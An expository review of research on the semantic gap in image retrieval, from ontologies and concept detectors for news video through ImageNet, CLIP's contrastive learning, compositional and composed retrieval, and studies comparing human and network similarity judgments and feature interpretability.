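*The Reality of the Semantic Gap in Image Retrieval* (Enser, Sandom and colleagues, 2006) reproduces the entry for "Dogs" from a thesaurus that the US Library of Congress compiled for describing pictures. The entry lists "Animals" as a broader term, bulldogs, greyhounds and poodles among the narrower terms, and kennels, dog shows and dog licences among the related terms. Looking up "Puppies" leads to the same entry. Full ontologies have more types of relation, but these are enough to run a search.

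Suppose a user types "animal in the snow", and the system has detectors for dogs and for snow but none for animals in general. Because the ontology lists dogs as animals, the system can use the dog detector. It then returns the pictures in which it detects both a dog and snow.

The table gives invented numbers for a collection of 100,000 pictures in which dogs are the only animals. Each detector responds to 80% of the pictures that show its concept and wrongly responds to 2% of those that don't. The two detectors make their mistakes independently.

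| What the picture shows | Pictures | Chance that both detectors respond | Expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog and snow | 50 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 32 |
| A dog, no snow | 950 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 15 |
| Snow, no dog | 1,950 | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 31 |
| Neither | 97,050 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 39 |

The user gets about 117 pictures, of which 32 are right, and the search misses the other 18 of the 50 right pictures. Each concept added to the query makes the search miss more of them. With five concepts, detectors of this quality would find only about a third of the right pictures, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

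Assuming that the detectors make independent mistakes is optimistic, because a pale, blurry photograph may wrongly set off both. If half the pictures that wrongly set off one detector also set off the other, the chance in the last row rises from 0.0004 to 0.01. The search then returns about 970 pictures with neither a dog nor snow, and only 3% of the results are right.

The ontology can also multiply mistakes. If a system had detectors for 50 kinds of animal, it might label a picture "animal" whenever any of them fired. If each detector wrongly fired on 2% of the pictures without an animal, about 64% of those pictures would be labeled "animal".

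Most systems reduced these losses by using a confidence score from each detector instead of a yes or no. *Simulating the future of concept-based video retrieval under improved detector performance* (Aly, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a search for President Obama, where a detector of US flags is often useful. The detector's scores might be too low to report a flag in any shot, but they can still rank some shots as more likely to contain one. With scores, however, the system must determine which concepts matter to a query and how much weight to give each. Relevance feedback had used the user's marks to do this.

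### Working from both ends

*Mind the Gap* (Hare, Lewis and colleagues, 2006) divides the distance between a picture and its meaning into levels. Above the raw image are its low-level features, then objects, then the names of the objects, and finally the full meaning, which includes how the objects relate to each other and to the world outside the picture. A system might correctly label people and buildings without recognising a demonstration involving police and students. Hare and colleagues observed that most automatic methods tackled the step from features to names, while users usually phrased their requests in terms of the full meaning.

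Their own method for that step placed pictures and words in one space. They started with a table that had a column for each training picture and a row for each keyword and each of 64 colour bins. A matrix factorisation compressed the table to 43 dimensions, placing words and colours that often occur together close to each other. The system could then place a new picture using its colours alone. When a user typed "horse", it ranked pictures by the angle between their positions and the word's. "Horse" and "foal" lie close together in such a space, so a search for one can also find the other. A system that attaches fixed labels might label a horse "foal", and a search for "horse" would then miss it.

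Hare and colleagues trained the system on 4,500 photographs from the Corel stock collection and tested it on 500 more. They compared it with an earlier system, which treated labelling as translating image regions into words, on the 15 queries where the earlier system had done best. At the same recall (the share of relevant pictures found), the colour-based system had higher precision (the share of results that are relevant) on nine of the 15. Its precision was 0.54 against 0.17 for "snow", but 0.24 against 0.27 for "horses".

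They were somewhat surprised that plain colour histograms did so well, and took it partly as a sign that the Corel pictures were simple. Another group had already labelled this collection remarkably well using only overall colour. The high score for "snow" is therefore weak evidence that the system could recognise snow. It may have been attaching the word to whiteness, a proxy cue like the orange disc in the search for sunsets.

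The Southampton researchers approached the gap from above by building ontologies for particular fields. One project combined image analysis with an ontology for breast screening, so that doctors could use measurements, descriptions and case notes together. Another linked museum records to an ontology of cultural objects. Both fields were narrow and had specialist vocabularies, and much of the meaning came from written records. Hare and colleagues thought "a tentative bridge" would emerge if systems could connect automatic labels to such ontologies, but they considered the features inadequate and the existing labels and ontologies "far from rich". According to *Bridging the semantic gap in visual information retrieval*, DHCommons' summary of the wider 2004–2007 project, the "further reaches" of the gap remained beyond the systems of the time.

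### Hundreds of detectors for television news

The largest vocabularies of this period were for television news. Research groups could compare their methods on news video because TRECVID, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave them all the same video and queries.

Chang (2007), of Columbia University, reports that news and intelligence analysts, librarians and researchers together defined 834 concepts for the Large-Scale Concept Ontology for Multimedia (LSCOM). Annotators then labelled more than 61,000 shots for 449 of these concepts, making 33 million judgments. Columbia released detectors for 374 of the concepts. MediaMill, a project at the University of Amsterdam, started with 101 concepts of its own and by 2007 offered 491 detectors that covered both lists.

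The LSCOM vocabulary was meant to contain concepts that were useful, detectable and observable. These criteria are sensible for training detectors, but they can conflict. A concept might be very useful to a news researcher but be excluded because it isn't observable in any shot.

Even with a long list of concepts, people didn't know which ones would help a search. In *Which Thousand Words Are Worth a Picture?*, Lin and Hauptmann examined an archive annotated with more than a thousand concepts to find out which kinds were worth indexing. Kennedy and Chang (2007) used the results of an ordinary search to choose concept detectors. Their method found detectors whose scores correlated with those results, then used them to reorder the list. This raised search accuracy by 15% to 30% on the TRECVID tasks of 2005 and 2006.

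The improvement shows that a large vocabulary can be useful even when it lacks the query's own concept. It also shows that retrieval need not depend much on what the concepts are called. If a "flag" detector helps to find a politician, the system is using the flag as a proxy cue, and the detector could work just as well if it actually responded to stripes.

### Would 5,000 concepts be enough?

In 2007 the largest sets had about 500 concept detectors. *How many high-level concepts will fill the semantic gap in news video* (Hauptmann, Yan and Lin, 2007) estimated that fewer than 5,000 concepts would probably make searching a typical collection of broadcast news about as accurate as searching text on the web, even if the detectors had a mean average precision of only 10%.

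Average precision measures how good a ranking is. It is calculated by finding the share of results so far that are correct at each correct result, then averaging these shares over all the correct items. If every tenth shot in a detector's ranking shows snow, until no snowy shots are left, the average precision is 0.10. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the average over many concepts or queries. A detector with a MAP of 0.10 is therefore wrong much more often than it is right near the top of its list, and the estimate depends on combining many such detectors.

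Hauptmann and colleagues reached their figure by simulation. They began with human labels for 300 LSCOM concepts, which act as perfect detectors. To simulate worse ones, they flipped labels at random until the accuracy fell to a chosen level. Aly and colleagues describe how the simulation then scored a shot $d$ for a query $q$:

$$\text{score}_q(d) = \sum_i w_i f_i(d),$$

where $f_i(d)$ is 1 if the simulated detector reports concept $i$ in the shot and −1 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that concept for the query. An optimisation procedure found the weights that gave the best results, which is possible only if one already knows the right answers. Hauptmann and colleagues assumed that a real system, which has to guess the weights, would do half as well. They then extrapolated from 300 concepts to larger numbers.

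Many poor detectors can add up to a good one because random mistakes tend to cancel out. But they cancel only to the extent that they are independent. If each detector's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ errors has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If $\rho = 0$, the variance of the average keeps falling as the vocabulary grows, but if $\rho = 0.1$, it never falls below $0.1\sigma^2$. The average over 5,000 detectors is then about as steady as the average over ten independent ones. Real detectors computed their scores from much the same features of the same shot, so some correlation was likely, and flipping labels at random leaves this correlation out.

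Aly and colleagues also objected that real systems used confidence scores and that real detectors were not all equally accurate. Their new simulation drew each score from one of two bell curves, depending on whether the shot showed the concept. It still assumed that different detectors err independently. They found that with about 100 concepts, detectors would need a MAP of at least 0.60 for searches to reach a MAP of 0.20, which they considered good enough for practical use. The real MediaMill detectors in their tests had a MAP of 0.15.

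They also simulated perfect detectors, with weights calculated from the right answers. The best methods reached a search MAP of about 0.36 with 101 concepts and 0.39 with 374. Real detectors reached only 0.10 with similarly favourable weights, so better detectors would have helped a great deal. But even perfect detectors for 374 concepts left searches far from perfect. A better formula for combining the scores might have raised these figures, but it could not have added concepts missing from both lists.

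When Aly and colleagues estimated the weights from a separate set of videos, as a real system would have to, all four search methods did worse with 374 concepts than with 101. They thought the likely cause was that a longer list gives a system more chances to choose the wrong concepts. The simulated detectors were also somewhat less accurate on the longer list, which may have contributed. *Can High-Level Concepts Fill the Semantic Gap in Video Retrieval?* (Hauptmann, Yan and colleagues, 2007) describes a user study in which people also couldn't predict which concepts would help their search.

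These studies make the figure of 5,000 look optimistic, mainly because it depends on independent errors and on weights that come within half of the best possible result. They don't refute it, because none of them built and tested such a vocabulary.

### Detectors on unfamiliar programmes

Detector scores were also inflated because researchers usually trained and tested detectors on material from the same source. News programmes use the same studios, presenters and graphics every day, and they repeat footage. In one TRECVID test set of 13,277 shots, Aly and colleagues noticed correlated scores for about 2,000, which suggested they were near duplicates or very similar. A detector trained on footage from the same studio can get "news presenter" right by recognising the studio, without having learned anything that would apply to another channel.

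Yang and Hauptmann, in *(Un)Reliability of video concept detection* (2008), tested detectors on material from outside their training domain. Most detectors built with the standard methods generalised poorly. Detectors for frequent concepts tended to be more reliable. Support vector machines, the usual classifier, performed about as well as a method that stores its training examples and labels a new shot according to the most similar ones. Yang and Hauptmann concluded that the support vector machines had learned little beyond memorising most of the positive examples.

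This matters for the estimate of 5,000 concepts because, if detectors have overfitted to one broadcaster's programmes, many will fail together on another's, and adding more of the same kind won't cancel the errors.

Snoek and Smeulders, two members of the Amsterdam group, thought this picture too bleak. *Visual-Concept Search Solved?* (2010) compared a leading system from 2006 with one from 2009 on 36 widely used concepts. The comparison used 85 hours of news from China, Lebanon and the United States and 56 hours of Dutch documentaries, and tested detectors both on the kind of video they had been trained on and on the other kind. Both systems were less accurate on the unfamiliar kind, but accuracy doubled on both kinds between 2006 and 2009.

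The two results are compatible. Detectors were unreliable outside their training domain, but they were improving quickly. Researchers had worked a lot on the 36 concepts, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the hundreds of others, especially the rare ones. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat the failures of 2008 as a permanent limit on what a detector can learn.

### What people asked picture libraries for

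Most detector research measured success on concepts that researchers had chosen. Peter Enser, Christine Sandom and their colleagues looked instead at the requests people sent to picture and film archives. One study of film archives, which Hare and colleagues cite, found that 68% of requests included at least one unique thing, such as a named person, place or event. One request was for "Stirling Moss winning Kentish 100 Trophy at Brands Hatch, 30 August 1968". In their experience, requests based on colour, texture or shape were very rare.

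*Towards a Comprehensive Survey of the Semantic Gap in Visual Image Retrieval* (Enser and Sandom, 2003) distinguishes between what a viewer perceives directly, general interpretations such as a person's occupation or mood, and specific interpretations such as a name. Concept detectors mostly supplied general terms such as "person" or "building". Correctly detecting a person, a building and a crowd hardly narrows a search for a particular politician in a particular year.

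Requests also concerned time, significance and abstract ideas. Enser and colleagues collected examples such as the first Wembley cup final in 1923, New York police in summer in the 1950s or 1960s, and grief and mourning in nineteenth-century Britain. Other requests specified what should be absent, such as one for John F. Kennedy with a woman other than his wife or his mother. One person wanted pictures to illustrate that irresponsible parents still buy dogs as presents for children, and the thesaurus entry for dogs would help with only a small part of that request.

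The same pattern appears in how archives describe pictures. Enser and colleagues sorted the 143 terms that cataloguers had given to six pictures of the Taj Mahal. Of these, 49 named kinds of object, such as a dome or a tomb. The others included names, dates, places, related ideas, historical context, and moods or meanings such as love and remembrance.

Enser, Sandom and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Facing the reality of semantic image retrieval* that time, place, significance and abstract ideas are often not directly visible in an image. Automatic methods dealt only with visible features, and only at a general level.

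These studies covered managed collections. Many users were journalists, historians or other professionals, and captions already let users find pictures by name and date. People browsing their own holiday photographs may want different things. Enser and Sandom also expected searching by content to work well for trademarks, fabric patterns and some technical drawings, where users care mostly about appearance. But for the archives they studied, a much better detector for "building" would still have left most requests unanswered.

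### Three different failures

A search by concept can fail because the vocabulary lacks the concept, the detector is unreliable, or the concept is not in the image, and each cause has a different remedy.

| What went wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary lacks the concept | A user wants a Norfolk Terrier, and the list has only "dog" | Adding the concept and collecting examples |
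| The detector is unreliable | A "snow" detector responds to white tablecloths | More varied examples, or better features |
| The concept is not in the image | A user wants the first women deacons in the Church of England | A caption or another record |

In Aly and colleagues' simulation with perfect detectors, the best search MAP stayed below 0.4, so detector accuracy cannot have been the only problem. The remaining errors must have come from the vocabulary, the way the system combined concepts, or information missing from the shots.

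If two pictures with identical pixels could need different labels, the concept being labelled depends on something outside the image. For example, the archives had a photograph of the Archbishop of Canterbury ordaining the first women deacons at Canterbury Cathedral in February 1987. A photograph of a later ordination could look just the same, but it would not show the first women deacons being ordained. No detector that receives only the pixels can tell the two photographs apart, however many examples it has learned from.

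Names are a different problem. The Taj Mahal is plainly visible in photographs of it, so a system that fails to name it either lacks the name in its vocabulary or has a poor detector, and more training can help. But named people, places and objects are practically unlimited in number, and new ones keep appearing, so a list written in advance will always be missing some.

Dates are somewhere in between. Hare and colleagues describe a request for "A photo of a 1950s fridge", which a picture library met with the help of a caption dating the photograph to about 1952. A detector could learn to infer the decade from the shape of the fridge door and the clothes of the woman beside it. But it would be relying on style, so it could misdate a modern advertisement with a retro fridge.

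### WordNet, ImageNet and the value of a taxonomy

The most influential concept vocabulary came from WordNet, a dictionary project that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in the 1980s. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the nouns in a hierarchy, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. Jia Deng, Wei Dong and colleagues (2009) used this hierarchy to organise *ImageNet*, a collection of labelled photographs. For each set of synonyms, they gathered candidate pictures from internet search engines and paid online workers to check whether the pictures showed the concept. ImageNet eventually contained about 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 categories.

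A hierarchy lets a system treat some mistakes as smaller than others. One simple measure of the similarity between two categories $u$ and $v$ is

$$s(u,v) = 1 - \frac{h(u,v)}{h_{\max}},$$

where $h(u,v)$ is the height in the tree of the lowest category that includes both, and $h_{\max}$ is the height of the whole tree. In a small tree with "poodle" at height 0, "dog" at 1, "animal" at 2 and "thing" at 3, a poodle and a bulldog have a similarity of 0.67, a poodle and a horse 0.33, and a poodle and a lamp 0.

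Jia Deng, Alexander Berg and Li Fei-Fei applied this idea in *Hierarchical Semantic Indexing for Large Scale Image Retrieval* (2011). Their system estimated the probability that each picture belonged to each category, then compared two pictures by adding up the similarities of all pairs of categories, weighted by those probabilities. If a picture's probability was split between poodle and bulldog, the picture still counted as close to other dogs. Using the hierarchy substantially improved searches for similar images. In *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval* (2019), Barz and Denzler trained networks to place pictures so that the distances between categories matched the hierarchy, which made the search results more consistent in meaning.

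These successes show that ontologies helped, but they have a limit similar to the one in the early feedback experiments. When a system is scored with partial credit based on the same tree that guided its training, a high score shows that it has learned the tree, not that the tree matches what a user wants. For the person who wanted to illustrate dogs as thoughtless presents, a child with a gift box would be more useful than a wolf, but the hierarchy places the wolf much closer to the dog.

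The labels also turned out to be valuable as training data. Later neural networks trained on the labelled examples learned features that worked well beyond the original list of labels. The vocabularies succeeded far more clearly in this role than as a complete set of terms for describing pictures.

A fixed vocabulary also reflects its makers' choices. Kaiyu Yang, Klint Qinami and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, audited the 2,832 ImageNet categories for kinds of people. They judged 1,593 of them unsafe, because the label was offensive in itself or could be offensive when applied to someone's photograph. Of the other 1,239, only 158 were visual enough for people to identify reliably in pictures. The problem was much smaller in the 1,000-category competition set, the best-known part of ImageNet, because only three of its categories were kinds of people.

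ImageNet took its offensive labels from WordNet, which contained them because it recorded English nouns, whether or not anyone could see that a noun applied to a person. Once WordNet's hierarchy became a list of things to illustrate, somebody had to find pictures for every entry, including those that described nothing visible. A portrait can't show that its subject is a philanthropist, for example. A detector trained on portraits with that label will still score every new face, basing the score only on clothes, age, surroundings and whatever else the training pictures happened to share.

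## Did learned features close the gap?

Engineers designed the features of early retrieval systems, then looked for ways to connect them with concepts. From 2014, researchers increasingly let neural networks learn the features, first from category labels and later from captions. This greatly narrowed the semantic gap for ordinary requests. Users can now type a phrase that isn't on any predefined list and usually get suitable pictures. Requests that depend on how the parts of a scene relate to each other are still harder. Many of the learned features are also difficult for people to understand.

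### Features borrowed from a classifier

Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval*, took a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories and used it to find pictures of the same object or scene. For each picture, they recorded the activations of one upper layer as a vector, which they called a neural code, and scaled it to length one. They then ranked the collection by distance from the query's vector.

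On a standard Oxford landmarks test of 5,062 photographs, the best codes reached a mean average precision of 0.435. The best earlier method of comparable size, which summarised hand-designed measurements of many small patches, reached 0.676. On a set of holiday photographs, the codes scored 0.749 and the earlier approach 0.774. The codes were not yet an improvement, but they came surprisingly close on the holiday photographs, given that nobody had trained the network for this task.

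The sixth of the network's eight layers worked best. The last layer did considerably worse. Its 1,000 outputs have names such as "poodle" and resemble the concept vocabularies of the 2000s. The unnamed outputs one or two layers earlier seem to have kept distinctions that the named outputs lost, although the network needed the names for training.

Babenko and colleagues then retrained the network on other pictures. One set had 213,678 photographs of 672 landmarks, and another showed 300 household objects on a turntable. The table gives the sixth layer's results on the Oxford buildings and on a collection of small indoor objects. For the indoor objects, the score is the average number of correct pictures among the top four.

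| Training | Oxford buildings | Indoor objects |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories only | 0.435 | 3.43 |
| Then landmarks | 0.545 | 3.29 |
| Then household objects | 0.393 | 3.56 |

Each kind of retraining improved retrieval for pictures like those used in the retraining and worsened it for others, but retraining on a large collection of scenes didn't help at all. Babenko and colleagues thought this was because each category in that collection contained different places with the same use, while the retrieval tests counted only pictures of the same place as a match. The learned features depended on what counted as "the same" in the training labels.

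### Better at buildings, slightly worse at lakes

Later systems trained the network for retrieval directly. According to Barz and Denzler, Gordo and colleagues were among the first to succeed, using a triplet loss. Each training example has three pictures: an anchor $a$, a picture $p$ of the same landmark, and a picture $n$ of a different one. In its usual form the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m + d(a,p) - d(a,n)\big),$$

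where $d$ is the distance between two feature vectors and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2, another photograph of the same castle is at distance 0.5, and a photograph of a different castle is at 0.6. The loss is 0.1, so training will pull the first pair together and push the second pair apart. This is right for someone who wants that castle. For someone who wants castles in general, the training has just separated two good results.

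Barz and Denzler tested whether progress of this kind carried over to searches by meaning. They ran a series of well-known retrieval methods from the deep learning era on a revised, harder version of the Oxford buildings test and on MIRFLICKR-25K, a collection of 25,000 Flickr photographs labelled with 25 concepts such as "lake", "sunset" and "portrait". Most of these photographs have several labels. To avoid ambiguous queries, Barz and Denzler used only the 3,054 with a single label, and counted a result as relevant if it shared the query's label.

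Successive methods became steadily better at finding pictures of the same building, but slightly worse at finding the same kind of picture. On that second task, simpler, more general features did better than the specialised ones. Barz and Denzler concluded that the semantic gap "has rather become larger than smaller".

The experiment is good evidence that progress on one task did not transfer to the other, and the triplet loss may explain why. It is weaker evidence that the gap itself had grown, because anyone looking for lakes in 2020 could still use the older features. The test also covered only part of the gap. Barz and Denzler chose queries with one label, which removed the problem of deciding which of several correct interpretations a user wants. Every query was also a picture, so the user could not name the concept.

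### Learning from captions

A year later, OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) argued that a fixed list of categories limits a vision system because every further concept needs new labelled examples. Text from the web already describes a wide range of things. They trace the idea of learning from text to a 1999 paper by Mori and colleagues, who tried to improve content-based image retrieval by predicting the nouns and adjectives in documents paired with images.

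CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, which produce vectors in the same space. Hare and colleagues had also put pictures and words in one space in 2006, but with far fewer photographs and only colour to go on. CLIP learned its features from 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the vector of picture $i$ and $v_i$ the vector of its caption, both of length one. The contrastive loss is

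$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for a picture, among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right picture for a caption. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count.

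Suppose a batch has three pairs and the temperature is 0.07, its initial value in CLIP's training. If a photograph of a sunset has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 to the other two, the first fraction is 0.77. If training raises the photograph's similarity to its own caption to 0.40, the fraction rises to 0.93 and the loss falls.

The loss rewards the model for telling each true pair from the false ones in the same batch. In a batch of three pairs, an orange disc might be enough to identify the sunset. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs and would often include lamps, oranges and other sunsets, so a simple proxy cue would fail more often. But training still rewards any cue that separates the pairs, whether or not it is the concept in the caption.

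To search with CLIP, a user types a phrase and the system ranks pictures by how similar their vectors are to the phrase's. The same method can classify pictures if the phrases are category names. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard earlier network, this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs ResNet-50 was trained on. A similar attempt in 2017 reached only 11.5%.

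### The 2020 conclusion after CLIP

Caption-trained networks have roughly the opposite strengths from the systems that Barz and Denzler tested. They are good at finding pictures of a kind of thing but often poor at finding pictures of a particular building. On the revised Oxford test, *MOFI* (2023) reports that one of the larger CLIP models scored 44.8% on queries of medium difficulty and 18.2% on hard ones. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, scored 72.9% and 49.5%, although its training data included more pictures like those in the test. Its successor did better still, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports that most caption-trained models were far behind it at recognising particular landmarks and artworks.

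Testing on landmarks may exaggerate the difference. In *ILIAS* (2025), a large test with many types of object, the caption-trained model SigLIP was better overall than DINOv2 at finding other images of the same object. DINOv2 led in categories such as architecture and sculpture, possibly because its training set included landmarks and artworks.

*Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved* (2025) compared searching for a category by typing its name with searching by example pictures. The name alone was a strong starting point, and it beat five example pictures even when DINOv2 supplied the picture features. This is probably because pictures are ambiguous. Five photographs of dogs may also share grass, daylight and a ball, and a system can't tell which of these the user cares about. Typing "dog" specifies it, as typing "daydreaming" does for the painting of the woman at the castle window.

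Searching with a picture also requires CLIP to compare pictures with each other, but its training loss compares pictures only with texts. *Cross the Gap* (2025) converted the query picture into a representation in the text space, so that the system again compared text with pictures, which consistently improved the results. Researchers still dispute the explanation, and *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) re-examines it.

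Together, these comparisons limit the conclusion of the MIRFLICKR experiment, though none of them repeats it. Features tuned to particular objects did not help with meaning, and systems that match pictures with captions show the same split. *FiCo-ITR* (2024) found that the models best at finding the exact match for a caption were not ahead when any picture of the right category counted as correct. But the gap did not keep widening for users, because after 2021 they could search with features learned from descriptions.

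### Word order, relations and negation

The best systems now make few mistakes on ordinary captions. The model trained in *CORE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the right photograph among the first ten results for 99% of captions in Flickr30K and 89% in COCO, two standard collections. Captions that use the same words for different scenes are harder. Many systems give nearly the same vector to "a white plate and a black chair" and "a black plate and a white chair".

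The contrastive loss helps to explain this. A batch will rarely contain both captions, so a vector that records only which things are present is usually enough to pick out the right pair. As *NEGATE* (2026) recounts, models performed near chance on Winoground, one of the first tests for this problem, when two captions had the same words in different orders. Another test, ARO, covers relations and attributes, and also checks whether a model can identify the correct caption among reordered versions of it.

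Song and colleagues compared two ways of using a current vision-language model. An embedding model turns the query and each picture into separate vectors, which is fast because the system can compute the pictures' vectors in advance. A reranker processes the query and one picture together and scores the match, which is too slow for a whole collection but works for a short list. The table gives accuracies for their larger models of each type.

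| Test | Separate vectors | Query and picture together |
|---|---|---|
| Which attribute belongs to which object | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| One word replaced | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Two words swapped | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Negation, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Both models build on the same family of networks, so much of the missing information is available when the network processes the query and the picture together, though some of it is lost in a fixed vector. Training the vectors to reproduce a reranker's rankings helped only modestly. Training can also remove an ability. One widely used reranker scored 0.26 on negation, while the general model it was trained from scored 0.74.

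Difficulty combining the parts of a scene explains only some of the errors. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) gave models a caption such as "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling", along with false versions, such as one that replaced the sofa with a chair. They also tested each part of the caption separately with the same substitutions, and counted a success only if the model got every part right. Models did better with the separate parts, but this difference explained only some of the decline as captions grew longer. Adding objects made objects harder to recognise, and adding attributes made attributes harder to match, while more context of another type usually helped. This held for CLIP-style models and for a much larger recent one. Part of the difficulty therefore resembles the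 one concept detectors had, where a query with five concepts failed if any one detector did.

### Searching with a picture and an instruction

In composed image retrieval, the query is a picture and a requested change, such as a photograph of bottles and the instruction "show three bottles of soft drink". This lets the user give an example and say which part of it matters, which early systems didn't allow. *Less is More* (2026) reports that its system ranks the intended picture first for 47% of queries in CIRR, a common test with everyday photographs, about eight percentage points more than the previous best method.

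Such scores may not show that a system combines the picture with the instruction. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, ran eleven current systems on four tests, once with the full query, once with only the text and once with only the picture. With the text or the picture alone, at least one system ranked the target in its top ten for 84% of the CIRR queries and 32% of the queries in a fashion test.

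People then checked 4,741 of the remaining queries and judged only 1,689 to be well formed. The most common fault was that many other pictures also fit the request. On the 303 well-formed CIRR queries, one of the strongest systems found the target in its top ten 24% of the time, compared with 70% on the whole test. Some of that drop was inevitable because the filter had removed every query that any system could solve the easy way, and Attimonelli and colleagues warn against treating it as a loss of ability. On another test, CIRCO, the same system dropped only from 86% to 71%, though just 42 queries remained. The systems can combine a picture with an instruction, but they do so less often than their scores on the full tests suggest.

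A user can also keep correcting the results. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sanity Check on Composed Image Retrieval*, tested eleven somewhat older systems on generated pictures. None ranked the right picture first for more than 17.5% of requests that involved negation. Liu and colleagues then had language models play the user, compare the top result with the target and describe the difference for the next search. On CIRR, the best system initially ranked 56% of targets first, and by the third round it ranked 84% first.

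This is another form of relevance feedback, but the user gives it in words and so can mention something that no earlier result showed. As in the 1998 experiments, simulating the user probably makes the task too easy, because the simulation has access to the target picture and the target never changes.

Abstract concepts are the least settled case. Given a picture of an astronaut on another planet, *Concept Retrieval* tries to return separate groups of pictures for ideas such as a journey of exploration or a heroic figure. It takes the pictures nearest to the query in an existing vector space and looks for one whose similarities to the others split clearly into high and low. The pictures most similar to that neighbour probably share an idea with the query. The method then removes that idea from the best-matching vectors and repeats the search to find the next one.

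The paper found no established way to score such results and proposed four measures, covering relevance, consistency and two kinds of diversity. All four use the same kind of vectors as the search, so a high score could partly reflect how those vectors encode similarity. The paper therefore also included human judgments of the results.

### Do networks and people group things alike?

A system can return the right pictures for a phrase and still group things very differently from the people who use it. The odd-one-out task is one way to test this. A person sees three pictures and chooses the one that doesn't belong. The network's choice is the picture left over when the two with the most similar vectors are paired. Guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time.

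Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected such judgments at three levels of abstraction in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). When two pictures belonged to one category and the third did not, networks trained to classify pictures or match them with captions agreed with people in 82% to 94% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. Other networks did worse, including one trained to write captions, which agreed in 70%. When all three pictures came from broadly different categories, the networks agreed with people in only 36% to 57% of cases, while people agreed with each other in 62%. Two general-purpose Google models from 2025 did about as well as the better vision networks. A standard image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds.

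This pattern fits how the networks learned. A classifier needs to separate lizards from everything else, but its labels don't require it to place lizards closer to dogs than to fruit. WordNet's hierarchy contained this information, but ordinary training on ImageNet's labels discarded it.

Muttenthaler and colleagues restored much of the missing structure. They adjusted one network to fit human judgments, used it to label a very large number of new triplets, and trained other networks on those labels. Agreement on the broad comparisons rose to between 66% and 69%. This could exceed the rate at which individual people agreed because the target was the majority's choice. The retrained networks also improved in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from a single example.

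*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that fitting different networks to odd-one-out judgments pushes them towards one shared arrangement and erases much of what distinguished them. High agreement after such training is therefore weaker evidence about the original networks.

A fixed arrangement is also limited because what counts as similar depends on what else is in view. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let one picture in each triplet change how the system compared the other two, and accuracy rose by up to 15%. That picture is a small, well-controlled version of the "given situation" in the definition of the semantic gap.

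### Was concept engineering a detour?

For finding pictures, there is a strong case that learning and scale solved the problem, and that the years spent on ontologies and concept detectors were mostly wasted. Users no longer depend on a fixed list of 500 or 5,000 concepts. The unnamed layers of a classifier were better for search than its named outputs. CLIP has no separate detector for any concept, yet it can rank pictures for phrases that no vocabulary included.

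But the learned systems did use the earlier work. The network behind the first neural codes was trained on ImageNet's labels. To collect CLIP's training data, Radford and colleagues searched for texts that contained any entry from a list of 500,000 words and names, to which they had added any missing WordNet entries. The captions were descriptions written by people, and there were more of them than any annotation project could have paid for.

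Learned features also didn't help with some requests, such as the one for the first women deacons, because a picture doesn't show whether the women in it were the first.

On the second reading, learned features narrowed the old gap between image features and meaning, but opened a new one between the features and people's understanding of them. A learned feature can be very useful for finding meaning even though nobody can say what it measures, whereas a colour histogram was easy to understand but had little to do with what a picture meant.

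The most direct evidence for a new gap comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision networks and showed people pictures that strongly activated each feature. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. In the other, they described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the clicking scores for the five networks of similar size, on a scale where 50 is chance.

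| Network | Learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 |

People also gave more fitting and more consistent descriptions of the label-trained network's features. They felt most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest clicking score. Across the six networks, performance on classification and other visual tasks didn't predict how understandable the features were. Features were more understandable in networks where they responded to small, definite areas, and in networks that agreed more with people about broad categories.

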